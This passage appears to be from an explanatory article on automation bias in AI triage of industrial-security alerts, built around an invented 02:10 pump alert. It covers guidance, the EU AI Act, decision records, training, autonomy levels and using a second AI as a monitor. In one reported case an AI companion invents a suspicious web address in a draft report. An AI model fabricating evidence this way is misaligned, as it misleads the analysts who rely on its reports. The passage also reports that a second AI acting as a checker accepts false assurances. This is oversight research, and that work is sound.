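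The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," which here means protecting people and property from the physical process. They add that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They don't specify which humans they mean, but they ask the company to define roles for its own staff, the AI's manufacturer, the OT supplier and any outside firm that integrates or runs the system, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. They also consider commitment from senior leaders essential, including the chief executive and the head of information security.

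They are more specific about logs, which should record the AI's inputs and outputs with their times and identify the AI separately from any ordinary user or machine. If an AI assistant closed tickets through the analyst's own account, the log would show that she closed the 02:10 alert even if she never opened it. With a separate identity for the AI, an investigator can tell which actions were hers and which were the AI's.

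Vendors should tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The agencies also suggest contracts that require details of a product's AI features and let the operator switch some of them off. Vendor warnings could help analysts with errors they cannot catch alone. If another plant discovers that the tool mistakes the use of stolen engineer accounts for maintenance, the 02:10 analyst should hear about it before she sees the same mistake.

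The guidance seems too optimistic about human oversight. It lists detecting and correcting AI errors among the benefits of keeping a human in the loop. But in Bono's trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed far more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared than analysts who worked without the verdicts. The agencies are more cautious about explanations and leave open whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for OT.

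The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. All the named companies except BP sell security products, but the guidance's call for vendors to disclose bad advice doesn't obviously serve their interests. Because Darktrace contributed, the guidance is not fully independent support for the accountability measures Carignan proposed at S4x26.

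### Does EU law require more?

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but this requirement probably doesn't cover the tool at 02:10. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

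Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, and the article sets no limit on how many wrong verdicts people may accept. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning on the screen, but the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The high-risk class includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A tool that only sorts security alerts should therefore fall outside this part of the class, even at a waterworks. It could fall inside if it also adjusted a pump or advised operators on process faults. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own, so a product with mixed uses would need a legal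 assessment.

The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

### A decision record for the 02:10 alert

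A plant can record how people and software reached a decision without waiting for a law to require it. The following record is an invented example in which the analyst phones the control room and learns that a contractor is working on the pump.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The account, workstation, PLC and time of the upload. No work order found. The analyst did not see the old and new programs |
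| Analyst's own judgement | 02:14, before seeing the verdict: "Don't know whether this was planned" |
| AI version and verdict | Triage model 4.2, logged under its own identity. "Benign, 94%, matches maintenance pattern", shown at 02:15 |
| Decision and reason | 02:23: closed. The shift operator, named in the record, can see the contractor at the pump and says he is changing the level at which it stops |
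| Reviewer | The day-shift control engineer, who will compare the new program with the approved copy and the operator's account |

The software can fill in the evidence automatically, but it should list only what the analyst opened. Otherwise a later reader might assume she had seen a warning in a log she never looked at. The entry about the two programs similarly shows the engineer what still needs checking.

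The analyst has to make a first judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, or that judgement may just repeat the verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this order in a simulated court case. In one of its experiments, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with wrong advice from an AI. Their judgements were less accurate when they saw the advice first. The participants were members of the public rather than security analysts, but judging first takes the analyst only a few seconds.

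The model's version matters because the vendor may replace the model before anyone asks about the alert. An investigator who doesn't know the version might run the same data through the current tool, get "suspicious, 70%", and wonder how the analyst could have ignored that result.

The analyst should write the reason for her decision herself. If the AI drafts it from the ticket, "matches maintenance pattern" may reappear as her justification, and the reviewer can't tell whether she believed it or just clicked "accept". One sentence is enough, and the reason for agreeing should be as long as the reason for overriding. If each entry takes two minutes, five high-risk changes a day would take 10 minutes of analysts' time.

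The reviewer should judge the decision before learning how it turned out. If the pump fails three weeks later and the company discovers that an intruder had altered the program on the contractor's laptop before he uploaded it, a reviewer who knows this will find the analyst's phone call inadequate. On the evidence in the record, she asked the right person and got a credible answer, so the company should look at why nobody compared the programs that morning. She has more to explain if the record contains no call.

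Analysts also need to know in advance who can read these records and why. If any wrong decision can lead to dismissal, they will soon write "confirmed by phone" and little else. The company could refer analysts who skip a required check to their manager, but respond to a mistake made after a proper check by changing the procedure. It could make an exception for false entries, since a record invented afterwards is worse than none.

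## Could training or fuller automation do the job instead?

Friction, feedback and accountability take up staff time on every shift, so a company might prefer to train the bias out of its analysts once, or to automate decisions where they add little. Training seems to reduce the bias without removing it. Automation suits many low-risk alerts, but closing every "benign" alert without human review would let the 02:10 change through.

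### Warnings and practice

The evidence supports the weaker of the two claims about training in IIoT World's article on S4x26, which is that companies shouldn't rely on training alone.

Telling people about the problem has had mixed results. A warning did not stop Skitka's students from following most of their aid's wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, a 2000 flight-simulation study, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wrong "benign" verdict leads to an omission error, so such training might not help at 02:10. Bono's trial can't show whether knowing the AI's error rates helped, because everyone who saw the verdicts also received those rates.

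There is better evidence for training people with an aid that makes mistakes. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them received wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had experienced failures later looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, though still not all of it.

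A later experiment suggests that the type of failure matters. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, from 2016, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. Some trained with an aid that missed faults, some with one that misdiagnosed them, and some with one that made no mistakes. Those who trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

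SOC analysts should therefore practise repeatedly with wrong "benign" verdicts as well as with attacks that raise no alert. After each case, the trainer can ask what evidence would have exposed the mistake. An analyst who learns that the tool accepts any maintenance entry from the same week as an explanation for an alert knows to doubt verdicts based on such entries.

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends training and keeping up manual skills, though keeping up the skills may be harder. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the field study of an AI companion in a university SOC, one analyst said after about three months, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The managers had given access only to experienced analysts, all with at least six months there. Analysts who join after the AI arrives will have no practice working without it unless the SOC arranges some. If the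 AI saves 10 minutes per alert and a plant has 10 alerts a day, working every tenth alert without it adds 10 minutes of work a day.

### Closing "benign" alerts unseen

Analysts' time is scarce, and on some alerts they almost never disagree with the AI. In the university study, the AI drafted a "benign" verdict on 38 tickets, and the published counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. Without automatic closure, many alerts may still not get a careful check. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global survey in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If analysts will ignore most alerts anyway, an AI could probably choose which ones to skip better than tired analysts or random selection would.

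Bono argues for closing emails the AI labels "benign" without review because analysts would probably agree with the AI anyway. This is true of most harmless emails, but his analysts disagreed with more than half of the AI's wrong "benign" verdicts.

The table applies his results to 2,000 emails that the AI labels benign, of which 100 are attacks. The hours are based on his average times for harmless emails, assuming those times are in minutes.

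| Who reviews the "benign" emails | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 46 | 266 | 60 hours |
| Analysts without AI | 17 | 665 | 80 hours |

Analysts who see the AI's verdict spend about 67 minutes for each attack they catch, compared with 58 minutes for those who don't. Hiding the verdict may therefore be the more efficient way to find attacks the AI misses, but it produces many more false alarms, and the difference in reading time was not statistically significant.

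Whether the rule reduces detection depends on how many attacks the AI calls benign. It called none benign in the original collection of emails, so the rule did not reduce detection there. Bono also considers an AI that recognises 80% of attacks. Under his rule, analysts would find 70% of all attacks, because they catch 88% of those the AI recognises. If they also reviewed the "benign" emails, they would find about 81%, because they would catch 54% of the remaining fifth. Bono compares the 70% only with the 79% that analysts found without AI. He treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the rule does not reduce protection, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real reduction.

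Reviewing every "benign" alert costs a plant a lot per attack stopped, because so few of the alerts are attacks. Suppose the invented plant, with 3,650 alerts a year and about one real attack, has an AI that calls one attack in five benign. Analysts who catch 54% of those would stop about one attack every 10 years. If each review costs $10 in staff time, the plant pays roughly $360,000 per attack stopped, and probably more, since people tend to miss more when attacks are rare. That price could be reasonable for safety controllers, since the August shutdown at Petro Rabigh cost about $938,000 in revenue, but it would be hard to justify for a reporting server.

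A plant could therefore use what the equipment controls to decide which alerts to close without human review, and rely on the AI's verdict only within the low-risk group. In the earlier design for a SOC with 200 alerts a day, 170 do not concern anything that can change the process. Closing all 170 without review would save about 28 hours of work a day at 10 minutes each, and the 02:10 alert would still reach a person. Some of the 170 could be an intruder's first steps, so the software should keep them and reopen them if a more serious alert follows from the same account or workstation.

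### Should an AI earn more autonomy?

Instead of choosing between review and no review, a company can widen the AI's authority as analysts come to trust it. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels, from manual work to almost complete autonomy. At level 1 the AI recommends, at level 2 it acts after a person approves, and at level 3 it acts alone in defined cases. They propose calculating autonomy as

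A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the AI, each from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights.

The formula has a serious flaw for a plant, because enough trust cancels out any risk. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the task is moderately complex (0.5) and the risk is the highest possible (1). With trust at 0.5, autonomy is about 0.63. With trust at 0.9, it is about 0.93, which is in the range for level 4, and with trust at 1 the AI is fully autonomous however dangerous the task. The formula also bases trust partly on past performance, and in a plant nearly all of that record comes from harmless alerts, so an AI that closed every alert would soon look trustworthy. A fixed limit on autonomy for dangerous actions would be safer, whatever the level of trust.

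The researchers tried the approach with CyberAlly, an AI assistant, in exercises where four attackers faced 10 defenders. The target was a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Its systems included depth sensors in the shipping channel, an iron ore conveyor belt and a driverless train. At first, analysts checked everything CyberAlly flagged. Later it handled routine alerts with less supervision, and in the train scenario it isolated PLCs after detecting abnormal commands to the components that control speed and unloading.

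Mohsin and colleagues report that investigations took one hour instead of three, the average response took 90 minutes instead of eight hours, and the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%. They describe no control group, so some of the improvement may come from defenders getting used to the exercises. They also did not deliberately introduce AI errors, so it is unclear whether the analysts' growing trust was justified. Analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks by CyberAlly, but the paper gives no count. Reversing a block is easy in a simulation, but on a real railway a train may already have stopped in the wrong place by then.

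*CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also discards alerts before anyone sees them. A two-day exercise yielded more than 60,000 messages. Removing background noise left about 2,500, and removing duplicates left 210. A classifier then compares each new alert with the 15 most similar earlier ones, and the software discards any alert it classes as benign.

The classifier appears to have caught 96.8% of suspicious alerts and so discarded about three in every 100. Its score rose to 99.97% when the researchers added 10 copies of each malicious alert to balance the data. If they made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, about 10 of the 15 neighbours used to classify a test alert could be copies of it, enough to decide the vote. The paper doesn't report which step came first. Either way, the data came from a single exercise, so the score is weak evidence of how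 well the filter would handle an attack that wasn't in the data.

### An AI that only gathers evidence

The companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* has much less authority. It can read tickets, search logs and look up devices, but it cannot close a ticket or change any system. If it makes a mistake, the direct harm is a wasted investigation.

Six analysts used the companion on 108 tickets. Their final reports included some or all of the text it drafted on 91% of the tickets, but they kept its verdict on only 67%. The analysts often knew something it couldn't look up. On 15 tickets, for example, the companion gave an uncertain assessment of connections through a tunnelling service, and analysts closed the tickets as benign because students at the university commonly run such software.

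The researchers say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much, but the way analysts changed the AI's verdicts gives a reason for doubt. According to the published counts, analysts made the verdict milder on 34 tickets and more severe on only two, both of which the AI had called uncertain. They never overruled any of the 38 "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and analysts had chosen which tickets to give the AI. In one draft, the AI invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where it came from. Analysts asked follow-up questions or gave further instructions on just 17 tickets.

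Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers estimate that the companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work had taken before.

The analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. After it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, they used it on 105 tickets in the next nine weeks. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have invented the images. At 02:10, a screenshot of the maintenance calendar would prove that the entry exists, but the analyst would still have to notice that it concerned a different pump.

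### Can a second AI check the first?

A second AI could review every alert without getting tired at night. However, language models may be prone to the same mistake as Bono's analysts. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations from four vendors to check code for security flaws and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that the code contained a safety check that was actually missing, and some were false alarms that an existing check was missing or gave no protection.

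False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true but 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the safety check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. The researchers then stated their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models, six of which showed the same imbalance.

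Warning the models was no more reliable than warning people. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new code, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. Having the model verify each claim in a separate step, and then listing the refuted claims, worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised one model's detection from 54% to 66%. A second model's detection rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain could have been chance.

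The separate step can also reject true warnings. When Liu and Gao asked one model to check individual claims, it rejected 45% of the true warnings along with 76% of the false assurances. A plant could let a second AI challenge "benign" verdicts, but it should be much more reluctant to let one dismiss alarms.

These models could settle each claim by reading the code, but the network traffic at 02:10 doesn't show whether the engineer's password was stolen, so a second AI with the same data would have no better evidence. Suppose the first AI wrongly clears 100 attacks, and the second normally misses one attack in five. If their mistakes were independent, 20 attacks would get past both, but far more could if both rely on the same maintenance calendar. The second AI should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and it should use other evidence, such as work orders and the approved copy of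 the pump's program.

### Giving a verdict and acting on the plant

An AI can judge what probably happened without controlling the process. Companies often call both diagnosis and control "automation", although the possible harm differs greatly.

| What the AI does without approval | What happens if it is wrong | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collects logs and work orders | Wasted time or a misleading summary | Yes |
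| Closes an alert | An attack continues unnoticed | Only if someone reopens the alert in time |
| Asks the control room about a change | An unnecessary interruption | Yes, though too many will teach operators to ignore it |
| Ends a remote session | A half-finished repair | Usually |
| Isolates a PLC or restores its old program | A halted process or a new hazard | Not the damage already done |

The message to the control room may be the most useful of these to automate. At 02:10 the software could message the operator to ask whether anyone is working on the pump, and alert the analyst if the answer is no or nobody replies. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on whether the AI classifies the change as benign.

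Plants already let safety controllers act without approval, but engineers have worked out beforehand what a safe shutdown involves. An AI that isolates a PLC acts on a guess about someone's intentions, perhaps in a situation nobody planned for. If unusual commands trigger automatic isolation, an intruder could also stop production by sending commands that look suspicious, without knowing how to damage the process.

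Automatic action can still be right when an attack would do damage within seconds and engineers have confirmed that the response is safe in every operating state. Ending a remote session that began outside the company may often meet both conditions, while isolating a pump controller may meet them only while the pump is idle.

### When the AI works faster than people can check

Insane Cyber, an OT security company, claims in *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* that an AI model produced a "solid first pass" of a real industrial investigation in about 10 minutes. Its chief executive, Dan Gunter, estimated that his best analyst would have needed about 120 hours. The claim is based on one investigation and Gunter's estimate. The company sells AI-assisted monitoring, and it published no comparison of the AI's findings with an analyst's.

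The company also describes an expert spending about an hour judging the AI's work. That hour brings the job to 70 minutes, so the gain is roughly a hundredfold instead of 720-fold, if the estimate is right. An AI working continuously would finish six investigations in the time an expert needs to review one. The company would have to hire six reviewers, leave five of every six investigations unchecked, or limit each review to 10 minutes.

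A short review can also miss an error made early in the model's analysis. Insane Cyber gives the example of a model that receives data from a mine's powerhouse, misidentifies the site as a power substation, and bases all its later work on that assumption. The company therefore divides its assessments into 11 to 15 stages. For instance, staff complete the equipment inventory before the model may draw conclusions from it. The company also labels each of the model's findings as observed, inferred or assumed.

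This lets an expert check a few important assumptions instead of redoing the whole investigation. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Confirming the two easiest to check raises that to about 86%. The stages are a sensible precaution, but the company has not shown how many errors they catch.

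Faster analysis could help with the 02:10 alert in another way. Insane Cyber says it has used its model to extract ladder logic from network traffic during program uploads and explain what the logic does. If this works reliably, the analyst would not need to wake an engineer just to learn that the new program changes the level at which the pump stops. She would still have to call the control room to find out whether anyone at the plant had asked for the change.
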